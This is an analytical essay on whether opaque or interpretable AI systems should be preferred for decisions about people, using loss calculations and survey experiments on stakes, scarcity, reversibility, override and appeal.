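Doctors who trust an interpretable system more may also follow it when it is wrong, which weakens this reply. The example of the 100 patients leaves out healthy people who undergo treatment because of a false alert. A trial could settle whether interpretability improves health overall for a given system by comparing patients' health instead of counting correct diagnoses, and its results would already include the effects of doctors' reactions. If patients did better with the opaque system, the argument about how doctors respond would no longer count against using it. Hatherley and colleagues could accept that result,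 since they reject only a general rule that accuracy comes first and allow that the risks of opaque systems may one day be acceptably low.

Their argument also assumes that a doctor stands between the system and the patient. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act without a doctor, but does not extend that judgement to all medical AI that lacks explainability. The two positions are compatible, because a doctor who receives an unexplained alert can check it in other ways, such as ordering a biopsy, and that check is missing when a system acts alone.

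### Double standards and the cost of error

If doctors may prescribe drugs they do not understand, perhaps agencies may also use AI systems they do not understand, since they already rely on people whose reasoning is unclear. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. They observe, in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, that humans are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and make up reasons afterwards. A benefits officer may refuse a claim out of tiredness or dislike and sincerely believe the reason was a missing form. An agency that accepts the officer's account can hardly reject a more accurate system only because its true reasons are unknown.

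Hatherley and colleagues concede that this is a powerful objection to banning opaque systems. It is compatible with preferring interpretable ones, because an agency that cannot inspect its officers' reasoning may still want to inspect its software's. The agency could also remove the double standard by auditing officers' decisions as strictly as the software's. Language models are more comparable to humans than the software of 2019 was, since both produce fluent reasons that may have little to do with how they reached the result.

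The argument from inductive risk concerns how much evidence is enough. Philosophers of science, beginning with Richard Rudner in 1953, have argued that the answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that wrongly stopping somebody's income support does nine times as much harm as wrongly continuing it. Officials who want to minimise expected harm should then stop the payments only if they are more than 90% sure that the person no longer qualifies:

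probability of not qualifying × 1 > probability of qualifying × 9

If both mistakes did equal harm, a probability of 50% would be enough. Treating one mistake as nine times as harmful as the other is a moral judgement that data cannot settle. A system's accuracy does not show this judgement because it counts both mistakes equally.

Many philosophers extend the argument to the choice between an accurate system and an interpretable one. A less accurate system gives more wrong results, and a less interpretable one has more faults that nobody notices, so whoever chooses must decide which risk is worse. Grote and Buchholz object that the facts sometimes settle the choice without any moral weighing. They think a trade-off is genuine only if one cannot have both qualities and neither option is clearly better. In the case of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, the most accurate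 model is clearly better, because biologists want predictions they can test in a laboratory and nobody understands protein folding well enough to insist on an explanation.

Decisions about people rarely have such a simple purpose. The benefits agency wants to pay the right claimants, but it also owes claimants decisions they can contest. If its accuracy gap is real, somebody has to weigh these aims against each other, and that is a moral judgement even if it appears in a technical specification.

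### Reversibility

People often assume that an irreversible decision makes an explanation more important. A simple calculation shows that it can also do the opposite. The numbers are made up for illustration. Let *q* be the share of errors that somebody catches and corrects, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *c* the cost of a correction. The expected loss per 1,000 cases is:

errors × [(1 − *q*) × *L* + *q* × *c*]

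An opaque system makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases. Its users find them hard to spot and catch only a tenth. An interpretable system makes 100 errors, but its users catch 70% of them. An uncorrected error costs 100 and a correction costs 10:

Opaque: 50 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10) = 4,550

Interpretable: 100 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 3,700

The interpretable system does less damage although it makes twice as many errors. Its advantage disappears if its users catch fewer than about 61% of them. It also shrinks as corrections become more expensive, which is one way to represent a decision that is harder to reverse:

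| | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse: a correction costs 10 | 4,550 | 3,700 |
| Hard to reverse: a correction costs 60 | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| Nobody can undo anything | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With these error rates and catch rates, the opaque system becomes the better choice once a correction costs more than about 23. On this calculation, high stakes alone are no reason to prefer either system, because if every loss and every correction cost ten times as much, both totals would grow tenfold.

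The result depends on *q*, and there is reason to doubt that interpretability raises it to 70%. Grote and Buchholz discuss experiments in which people used a statistical model to make judgements. In a 2021 experiment, participants could follow a simple model's predictions better than a complex model's, but their decisions were no better and they failed to correct the simple model's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment, people using interpretable models became overconfident in predictions that were obviously wrong. If users caught only a tenth of the interpretable system's errors, its loss would be 9,100, twice that of the opaque one. Grote and Buchholz warn against generalising from these results, since most participants were students or online workers without expertise, proper incentives or experience of the model. A benefits officer who works with the same system for years might do better.

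The formula also leaves out mistaken corrections. If users of the interpretable system overturned 1% of its 900 correct decisions, they would create nine new errors. At 100 each, these would raise the total loss from 3,700 to 4,600, slightly more than the opaque system's loss if its users overturned no correct decisions.

Explaining a recommendation before anyone acts on it can restore the case for interpretability. A transplant is irreversible, but the choice of recipient can be changed until the operation begins. If the surgeon reads the explanation beforehand, notices that the system used an outdated test result and chooses another patient, the mistake is easy to correct, and the figures in the first row of the table apply again. An explanation that arrives after the operation can only help future patients. Even an early explanation helps only if somebody has time to read it, and that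 time is limited because a donated kidney deteriorates.

A related concept in economics is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for irreversible environmental damage. Suppose an AI has classified a family's house as dangerous, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the city must decide whether to demolish it. Demolition brings a benefit of 20 if the AI is right and a loss of 100 if it is wrong. The expected value of demolishing the house today is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so it seems better than leaving the house alone. But suppose waiting a week costs 5 and an engineer's report will then show whether the house is dangerous. The city would demolish the house only if the AI was right, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13.

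Option value thus predicts that people will want more checks before an irreversible decision than before a reversible one, but not that they will want interpretability in particular. The engineer's report helps the city even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. An explanation has option value only if it gives people information that could change the decision while there is still time.

### Expertise, exposure and scale

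The expertise a decision requires affects who could use an explanation of it. Gate staff can see at once that a standby ranking does not account for a passenger's missed connection, but most patients could not tell a sound account of a brain scan from a false one. A radiologist could, and because experts are especially prone to reject algorithms they find opaque, an explanation written for radiologists may determine whether they use the system at all. The same text is unlikely to help the patient. Even experts cannot always check the reasoning, because in some fields the best specialists don't know the mechanisms. For simple decisions, staff may be able to check the result directly, so they might not need an explanation.

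People who are personally exposed to a decision have an interest in both correct results and fair treatment. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with its verdicts. But such systems will often be black boxes, and a patient whose doctor cannot give the reasons for an operation is poorly placed to consent to it. Someone with failing kidneys may still care more about receiving a suitable organ than about hearing the reasons. A healthy person can insist on explanations for transplant patients without being at risk from the additional errors of a less accurate system.

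People can also want an explanation out of self-interest. COMPAS relies on information that people type in. If each of its 130 factors has a 1% chance of a typing error and the errors are independent, a defendant's file has about a 73% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant who could see how the score was calculated might notice a wrong date of birth or somebody else's conviction and get the score corrected. Accuracy tests on clean data would not measure this benefit.

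Scale multiplies the benefit of accuracy, so four percentage points came to 4,000 mistakes a year at the benefits agency. It also multiplies any flaw that testing missed. A hundred benefits officers have different prejudices, some of which offset each other, while one system applies the same flaw to every claimant. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A hospital with different machines could have got much worse results without knowing why. Engineers who understand how a system works can find such a flaw and fix it for everyone at once.

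But scale also makes it easier to detect flaws without understanding the system. An agency with 100,000 decisions can compare the refusal rates of similar claimants and discover that one group fares worse, which it could not do with 50 decisions. Interpretability is therefore most valuable for faults that affect many people but leave no visible pattern in the results, for instance because the agency never learns which refusals were wrong.

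Psychological research on risk can help predict how the public will react to AI decisions. In the psychometric approach, which Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, people rate hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed can control them and how many people they could kill at once. Two groups of qualities explain much of the variation in these ratings. The first is dread, which includes lack of control, potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second is how unknown a hazard seems, which depends on whether it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Opaque AI resembles an unknown risk, and an irreversible decision about thousands of people has several of the qualities that arouse dread.

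This account suggests that people will demand explanations most strongly for irreversible, large-scale decisions, even when the loss formula favours the opaque system. The prediction is uncertain because, although an explanation may make a system seem less unknown, someone who dreads a fatal mistake could just as well insist on the system that makes the fewest. The account describes how people perceive risks, so evidence that the public wants explanations in these cases would not by itself justify accepting more deaths to provide them.

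## Experiments that measured all four features together

Testing that prediction requires people's views of all four features and their choices between accuracy and interpretability. Nussberger and colleagues collected both in two of their seven studies, which had 2,475 participants in total. The other five measured how much people value interpretability when they give up nothing for it.

| Study | Data collected | Participants | Task |
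|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | April 2019 | 170, US | Rate the importance of interpretability for 20 real uses of AI |
| 1B | January 2021 | 258, US | The same for a wide range of uses |
| 1C | January 2021 | 246, UK | As in 1B |
| 2 | October 2019 | 84, US | Rate it in five cases with varied stakes and scarcity |
| 3A | May 2021 | 261, US | Rate it for AI models that differ in accuracy |
| 3B | November 2019 | 112, US | Trade it against accuracy, after seeing every version of the five cases |
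| 3C | August 2021 | 1,344, US | Trade it against accuracy, judging one version of each case |

### Ratings when interpretability costs nothing

In the first study, half of the participants read about AI systems that recommend something to a human, and the other half read about systems that decide for the human. Both groups gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how much they wanted the system to be interpretable. Leaving the final decision to a human did not noticeably reduce that wish, although a modest difference could have gone undetected with only 170 participants. Ratings varied much more between uses, with medians of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

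Two of the researchers then sorted the uses by stakes and scarcity, knowing the hypotheses. For the 2021 studies, nine raters who did not know the hypotheses did the sorting. They agreed with one another 70% of the time about stakes and 84% about scarcity. The results were almost identical in the two countries, with an average rating of 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones, and uses that allocate something scarce scored almost 0.6 points above the rest.

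However, parole differs from photo albums in more than its stakes. Someone wrongly refused parole cannot get the lost months back, and most people think the decision takes training. In October 2019, Nussberger and colleagues therefore varied stakes and scarcity within five cases: allocating vaccines, sending first responders out in a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and ranking standby passengers. Each participant saw four versions of every case. Participants rated interpretability 0.85 points more important when stakes were high (*d* = 0.33) and 0.49 points more important under scarcity (*d* = 0.19). The effect of stakes was about the same with or without scarcity.

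The effect of stakes was a little over half as large as the gap between the different uses of AI. Some of that gap probably came from other differences between the uses, possibly including reversibility and required expertise. The sample was small, though, and the researchers excluded 36 of their 120 recruits for twice failing questions about the instructions.

The May 2021 study showed participants four AI models side by side, which were correct 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Participants' ratings of how much explanations mattered fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 at every level. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, the ratings should have been much higher for the model that was wrong 40% of the time than for the one that was wrong 10% of the time. They may want explanations for other reasons, such as checking that an allocation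 was fair. The researchers stopped at 90% because few models at the time did better, so the study can't show how people would judge an AI that is almost never wrong.

### A slider between accuracy and interpretability

The slider in studies 3B and 3C ran from complete accuracy with no explainability to complete explainability with no accuracy. The button started in the middle, and the ends were swapped for some participants, so a habit of dragging to the right could not create a false preference for either quality. Participants read that people would ideally want both qualities, but that more accurate systems are often less explainable in practice. Rudin disputes that trade-off for structured data.

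The researchers coded indifference as 0 and a preference for accuracy as negative. The average answer was −0.36 in 2019 and −0.32 in 2021. The article does not print the numbers at the ends of the slider, but its test statistics give an idea of the scale. In 2019, 112 people gave 20 answers each, which makes 2,240 answers, and the *t* statistic was 12.21:

standard deviation = 0.36 × √2,240 / 12.21 ≈ 1.4

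The answers vary so much that the ends of the slider must be at least about 1.4 from the middle. The average answer was therefore at most a quarter of the way from the middle to the accuracy end. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 40% of them were on the interpretability side. The phrase "Prioritize accuracy" in the article's title is true of the average answer, but participants disagreed a great deal.

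The significance test treats the 2,240 answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so it overstates the precision of the result. Even if every participant had given the same answer 20 times, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.6 to −0.1, which still excludes indifference.

A bigger problem is that the slider's ends favour accuracy. An AI that always correctly identifies who needs a vaccine is useful even if nobody understands it, whereas a perfectly clear AI that is always wrong is useless. Taken literally, the middle of the slider represents an AI that is right half the time, and the average answer in 2019 represents one that is right at most about 63% of the time. Hardly anyone would want such a system to hand out vaccines during a deadly epidemic, so participants presumably used the slider to show which way they leaned and ignored the percentages.

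*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025) reports a later experiment with more realistic numbers. Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, most of them British, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate but gave no insight into its decisions. The average and spread of the choices imply that about a third of participants picked each system, so participants didn't favour accuracy overall. However, the odds of choosing a more accurate system were almost twice as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring.

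The roles and cases differed from those of Nussberger and colleagues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the slider's extreme ends partly explain why responses leaned towards accuracy overall. The ends are less likely to explain differences between high and low stakes, since they were the same in every version.

Nussberger and colleagues also concede that their instructions may have made accuracy seem more valuable by defining a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer "mistakes". They defend their simple definitions by arguing that specialists struggle with these concepts too. Hunsicker and colleagues tested a similar wording effect by giving some participants the systems' accuracy rates and others the same systems' error rates. Participants who read about errors chose accuracy slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The result makes a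 large wording effect unlikely, though a moderate one remains possible.

### How stakes and scarcity moved the slider

High stakes moved the average answer towards accuracy by 0.42 in 2019 and by 0.28 in 2021. Scarcity moved it by 0.30 and 0.15. If the two effects simply add up, which is consistent with the results, the averages for the four kinds of case were roughly these:

| | 2019, each person judged all versions | 2021, each person judged one version |
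|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, ample supply | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Low stakes, scarce supply | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| High stakes, ample supply | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| High stakes, scarce supply | −0.7 | −0.5 |

People had almost no preference on average when the flu was mild and vaccine was plentiful. They favoured accuracy most when the flu was deadly and vaccine was scarce.

The article gives these effects as *d* values of 0.12 for stakes and 0.09 for scarcity in 2019, and 0.06 and 0.03 in 2021. These values look low, because dividing the shifts by a standard deviation of 1.4 gives about 0.30 and 0.21 for 2019, and 0.20 and 0.11 for 2021. The article does not explain the difference. With the larger value for stakes in 2021, someone who read a high-stakes version leaned further towards accuracy than someone who read a low-stakes version about 56% of the time, rather than the 52% implied by the article's value.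 The effect is small in either case. The evidence on scarcity in 2021 is also less clear than its *p* value of 0.008 suggests, because the article's confidence interval for *d* includes zero.

### Why people give up what they rate most highly

High stakes and scarcity made people rate interpretability as more important, but also made them more willing to give it up for accuracy. These answers are compatible because only the slider required a trade-off between the two, though Nussberger and colleagues call the attitudes "capricious".

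Suppose a woman rates the importance of an explanation and of an accurate allocation at 3 out of 5 each in a mild flu season. In a deadly season, she rates the explanation 4 and accuracy 5. She now values the explanation more, but she moves the slider towards accuracy because its rating rose further. The article reports no matching ratings for the importance of accuracy, so it is unknown whether real participants reasoned this way.

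They may not even have changed their priorities, because higher stakes could strengthen an existing preference without altering the relative value of the two qualities. Someone with a mild preference for accuracy might leave the button near the middle for a trivial decision and push it further when lives depend on the result. The near-zero average for low stakes and ample supply fits both explanations equally well.

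Keswani and colleagues also found that participants put accuracy before human-like reasoning. When told to assume that all systems were equally accurate, 86.6% could imagine situations in which they would prefer an AI that reasons as people do. But most participants called accuracy essential, while just over a quarter said the same about an AI that decides as they would with enough time and information. People may want human-like reasoning from an AI mainly once they are confident that it works.

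Ratings of importance are also a poor guide to priorities because people rate almost everything as important. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from late 2023 on 1,396 people who had said what they wanted from a chatbot and then scored its responses. Average importance out of 100 was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 87 for fluency. Such ratings hardly show which quality a person would sacrifice for another, so Chen and colleagues compared each rating with the same person's other ratings. The resulting priorities still matched behaviour only partly. People who prioritised a quality preferred models that other users had perceived as strong in it, but not responses that scored higher on a measure of that quality calculated from the text. The study concerned chatbot responses rather than decisions about people, but the same problem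 arises when researchers ask only how important an explanation is.

Financial incentives can widen the gap between what people say and what they do. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's predictions. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, and participants who saw them were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial, which suggests that people were avoiding an uncomfortable fact about the system rather than explanations in general.

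Nussberger and colleagues chose to study attitudes, a reasonable choice in 2019, because the debate about interpretable AI was taking place before such systems were in wide use. They also thought their findings might not carry over to real choices, such as a patient choosing between an uninterpretable diagnostic system that vastly outperforms doctors and an interpretable one that only slightly outperforms them.

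### Seeing one version or all of them

The effect of stakes on the slider was a third smaller in 2021 than in 2019, and the effect of scarcity halved. Nussberger and colleagues attribute both decreases to salience. In 2019, participants read about a mild flu and a deadly one in turn, which made the difference obvious. In 2021, participants read that the flu could be mild or deadly, but each judged only one of these cases.

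Research on evaluability (how easily people can judge an attribute) supports this explanation. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes a tendency to weigh attributes by how easy they are to judge instead of by how much they matter. Without a comparison, people often can't tell whether a quantity is large or small. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* adds that the attributes people can judge only by comparison are almost always quantities. The size of a vaccine supply is therefore hard to judge alone, whereas most readers can tell that a deadly flu is serious without reading about a mild one. This would explain why scarcity lost more of its effect than stakes did when people judged only one version.

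In a supplementary experiment, the researchers did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary. The effect of stakes was still statistically significant, but the effect of scarcity was not (*p* = 0.136).

The 2021 study also used a different recruitment platform, a more representative sample and slightly different descriptions, so comparing it with the 2019 study doesn't isolate the effect of salience. Participants who saw all four versions may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and adjusted their answers. Nussberger and colleagues predict that as AI spreads, people will meet more varied decisions and develop more stable preferences. If they are right, the larger effects found in 2019 may be the better guide to opinion today. Their data can't show whether they are right, because they stopped collecting them more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

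### Intellectual debt

Nussberger and colleagues see a danger in their results, which they describe using the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt". *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) uses the term for knowing what works without knowing why, as doctors did with aspirin for nearly a century. Like financial debt, it can be worthwhile but carries risks.

One risk of this debt is that nobody can predict how a system will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people could see no difference, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. Debt is also risky when systems interact. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon used a rule that set its price at 99.83% of a competitor's, while the competitor's rule set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they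 raised the price of an ordinary used book about flies by about 27% a day, until it reached $1.7 million. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but it would have been impossible to predict if both systems had been opaque.

Zittrain would accept intellectual debt for pizza recipes but worries about it in health care. Participants in the slider studies, by contrast, were most willing to give up understanding when the stakes were high. Nussberger and colleagues point out that unintended consequences do the most damage in these cases. They imagine a hospital where one AI makes diagnoses and another uses them to decide who receives a scarce treatment.

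This concern is reasonable, but the experiments do not show that the public knowingly accepts the danger. Each description was about a single AI working alone, and the slider made participants give up explanation to gain accuracy. Nobody told them that a system they could not understand might fail in ways that its accuracy rate did not show. If they had known this, they might have moved the slider less far toward accuracy.

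Another problem with opacity is that decision-makers can use an algorithm's supposed complexity as an excuse. As evidence, Nussberger and colleagues cite Stanford's 2020 plan for distributing its first Covid-19 vaccines, which put administrators ahead of frontline doctors. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. If the public comes to expect that important systems are beyond understanding, this excuse will be easier to make.

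### What the ratings of the four features can show

In both slider studies, participants also rated the four features for each of the five cases. The researchers then added ratings of this kind to their statistical model. In simplified form, a model with all four is:

slider position = *a* + *b*₁ × stakes + *b*₂ × scarcity + *c*₁ × reversibility + *c*₂ × expertise + *c*₃ × exposure + *c*₄ × scale

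The article reports that the effects of stakes and scarcity, *b*₁ and *b*₂, remained significant. It does not give *c*₁ to *c*₄, which would show whether the four features had any effect. The features may also have made a difference, because stakes and scarcity can remain significant either way. For example, if high stakes move the slider by 0.3 and each extra point of required expertise moves it by 0.2, a good model will estimate both effects.

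The design of the 2019 study almost guaranteed that stakes would still have an effect after accounting for the four features. Participants rated each feature once for the whole case, not separately for each of its four versions. A woman who called vaccine decisions irreversible gave one rating that applied to both the mild flu and the deadly flu, so it could not explain why her answers about them differed.

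The 2021 study is more informative. Someone who judged only the deadly flu case might have rated the decision as less reversible because the flu was deadly. Adding the reversibility rating to the model removes any part of the effect of stakes that came from this perception. Stakes still had a significant effect, so they probably do not matter only by making decisions seem harder to undo. This result does not show what effect reversibility has on its own.

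Required expertise is the only one of the four features for which the article reports the direction of an effect. Nussberger and colleagues found "tentative evidence" that people who think a decision needs more expertise give more weight to accuracy and less to interpretability. People may see little use in an explanation they would not understand, which Hunsicker and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the stronger preference for accuracy in medicine. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already care most about correct results may be more inclined to see a decision as difficult. For reversibility, personal exposure and scale, the article does not report whether there was no effect, an inconsistent one or one too small to mention. The researchers have published their anonymised data, so others could estimate all four coefficients.

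Even complete coefficients would be weak evidence, because the researchers did not vary the features and used only five cases. In all five, an AI decides who gets something or who gets it first. None involves surgery, a prison sentence or anything else that people would think takes a decade of training, so the ratings of expertise probably covered a limited range. Five cases also allow few comparisons, and cases such as hiring and insurance may differ in reversibility but also differ in many other ways. The main models allow each case to have its own average, so the estimates for the four features would depend largely on disagreements between people about the same case, which may reflect how they feel about AI in general. Nussberger and colleagues found that the effects of stakes and scarcity held up after accounting for participants' support for AI and knowledge of computer science. Those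 checks make their main results more credible, but they don't make up for the lack of experimental variation in the four features.

In a supplementary study that came closer to an experiment on exposure, the researchers compared the perspective of an affected patient with that of the person responsible for the decision and found no difference in stated attitudes towards interpretability. By contrast, in *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz found that people who took a patient's perspective favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly than those who took the perspective of a doctor or a neutral observer. These results need not conflict, because Krügel and colleagues asked about a trade-off, and a patient might want an explanation as much as a doctor does but be less willing to accept additional mistakes to get it. Imagining being a patient also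 differs from being likely to become one, which the exposure question in the slider studies measured.

All seven samples came from the United States or Britain, and Nussberger and colleagues accept that people elsewhere may judge AI differently. The researchers recruited the sample for the 2021 slider study to match the American population by age, sex and race, but 63% of participants had at least a four-year degree, a much higher share than among all American adults. The researchers also note reports that AI may disproportionately harm people on low incomes.

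## Experiments on overriding, appealing and undoing AI decisions

Nussberger and colleagues measured how reversible people thought a decision was, but did not vary it. Other researchers have varied something close to reversibility, but "reversible" can refer to at least four things, as the benefits agency whose software stops income support illustrates:

| | When | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
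| Override | Before the decision takes effect | An official rejects the software's recommendation, and the payments continue |
| Modification | Before the decision takes effect | An official halves the payments instead of stopping them |
| Appeal | Afterwards | The claimant asks for a review |
| Undoing the consequences | Afterwards | The agency pays the arrears, and the family gets its flat back |

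A decision can allow overriding, appeal or undoing without allowing the other two. A claimant can win an appeal after permanently losing their flat, and an agency that notices its own mistake can pay the money it owes without anyone appealing. Almost all of the experiments are about overriding, modifying or appealing decisions.

### Telling people that humans can override the computer

Kramer and colleagues asked participants whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, such as how long a convicted criminal should spend in prison and which adverts a consumer should see. They told some participants that humans could override the computers and others that humans could not. They ran the study three times, with 98, 98 and 100 people recruited online. The possibility of an override made no significant difference to their answers in any of the three studies, even when participants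 read a reminder of it before each question.

The article gives no effect size, and a modest effect could have gone undetected. If each sample was split evenly between the two groups, a study of 98 people had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.57. The three samples combined had the same chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.33. The main measure also averaged each person's answers over all 18 decisions, so an effect limited to the most serious decisions would have been hard to detect.

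Familiarity predicted people's preferences better. In the second study, people who had heard more about computers making a given decision, or had more experience of it, leaned more towards computers for 16 of the 18 decisions. In the third study, this was true of only 7. Age, attitude to risk and empathy showed no consistent relationship with preferences.

Kramer and colleagues then used their article about kidney exchanges to try to create familiarity. Across two experiments with 177 people, opinions on who should run the exchange moved an average of 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale. In a further experiment, 154 people imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinated such exchanges. This moved opinions 0.78 points towards computers. But when the researchers added that there was not yet enough data to show whether computers did it better, opinions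 moved 0.29 points towards humans.

One explanation Kramer and colleagues offer for this reversal is that mentioning a concern can create it. A guest who hears that there is no poison in the wine may start to wonder about poison. Similarly, telling people that humans can override the computer could reassure them but also remind them that it may go wrong, and the two effects could cancel out. The experiments did not test this.

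### Letting people change the result themselves

Being able to modify an algorithm's predictions has a large effect when participants hold that power themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how 20 real school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model, but knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned up to $5 for accuracy.

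Participants chose between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. Among those who would have to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much power people needed:

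| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result, however slight, more than the power to fix mistakes. The model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could hardly correct it, yet participants did not find being allowed to change forecasts by 10 percentiles much more attractive. Those who could change forecasts by 2 percentiles used only 1.33 of them on average.

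People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they change them, but here the option to make changes improved accuracy overall, because more people used the model, which forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant if they could modify them, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

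These results seem to conflict with those of Kramer and colleagues, and small samples are unlikely to be the whole reason. On roughly the same scale, the power to modify had an effect of about *d* = 1.0 in the laboratory and 0.5 online. An effect of either size would almost certainly have shown up in Kramer's three samples combined.

The more likely reason is that the two teams asked about different things. Kramer's participants judged a policy that would let an unnamed person override the computer. They had no part in that decision and nothing to gain from it. Dietvorst's participants held the power themselves and had money at stake. Their alternative to the model was their own judgement, which people tend to rate highly. Someone could reasonably want to adjust a forecast that determines their own bonus but not care whether a judge can adjust a sentencing program.

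Kramer's participants may also have assumed that humans can always stop a computer, in which case they would have learned little from the statement. A single experiment could test these explanations by giving the override to the participant in one version, to an official in another and to nobody in a third. If acceptance rose only when participants held the override, rules such as Canada's, which give the final decision to an official, might do little to reassure the public, even if they improved the decisions.

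### The right to appeal

People can rarely override or modify a decision about themselves, but they can often appeal against it. Horvath, James and colleagues varied the right to appeal in a UK choice experiment in December 2019, reported in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). All participants judged AI systems that process work visa applications. Half then judged systems for parking permits that left officials little discretion, and the other half judged systems for need-based parking permits, which left officials a lot of discretion.

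The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points:

| Change | Visa (1,958 people) | Parking, little discretion (925) | Parking, much discretion (996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Accuracy of 90% instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
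| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

For a permit based on need, losing the right to appeal mattered about as much as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 80%, or 20 times as many mistakes. In all three cases, losing the right to appeal mattered at least twice as much as losing access to information about the algorithm. Involving an official made little difference, and only the visa result is clearly distinguishable from chance.

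Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people mind the lack of an appeal less when an official has taken part in the decision, although they had expected human involvement to make up for other defects. In the visa task, an official's involvement reduced the penalty for having no appeal by 3 or 4 points, but the evidence was weak, and in the parking tasks there was no consistent reduction. People apparently don't see an official's involvement as a substitute for being able to challenge the result.

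Yurrita and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 267 people that varied explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision, for both high and low stakes. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. This fits the null result of Kramer and colleagues, who also varied what another person could do.

Horvath's participants read only whether an appeal was possible, not how long it would take, who would hear it or how often appeals succeeded, so they may have imagined a better procedure than most authorities offer. The article also does not report whether they cared less about appeals when the system was more accurate. If they saw an appeal only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have cared less, since a system that is right 99% of the time makes few mistakes. If they valued appeals just as much,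 they must have wanted them for some other reason. Horvath and colleagues could test this with the choices they collected.

### Appeals that go beyond correcting errors

One such reason is that people sometimes hope for an exception. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops held in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in November and December 2019. In each, 12 people discussed AI systems for tasks such as diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police.

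Many participants wanted what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. An appeal usually claims that a decision was wrong under the rules. Someone negotiating may accept that it was right but ask for leniency, for instance because a child's accident has left the family with medical bills. A jobseeker who lacks a qualification might offer to work for a trial month. Participants thought humans could respond to such requests but an AI could not.

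Some people even valued the inconsistency of human staff. An American described calling a credit card company at eleven and again at one and getting two different answers. Companies often automate decisions to remove this variation, with good reason, because customers who know to call twice have an advantage over those who don't. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that room to negotiate can allow bias and unfairness.

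People can also escape a bad decision by trying again elsewhere, without getting it reversed. Participants distinguished between decisions that offer only one meaningful chance, such as a trial, and those that offer several, such as a loan application. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same AI, a rejected applicant could send a thousand applications and get the same answer each time. Suppose a screening system wrongly rejects a good candidate one time in five. If five employers use different systems with this error rate, and the errors are independent, all five will reject her only about 3 times in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If they share one system that gives her the same result each time, all five will reject her one time in five, even though each rejection is just as easy to appeal.

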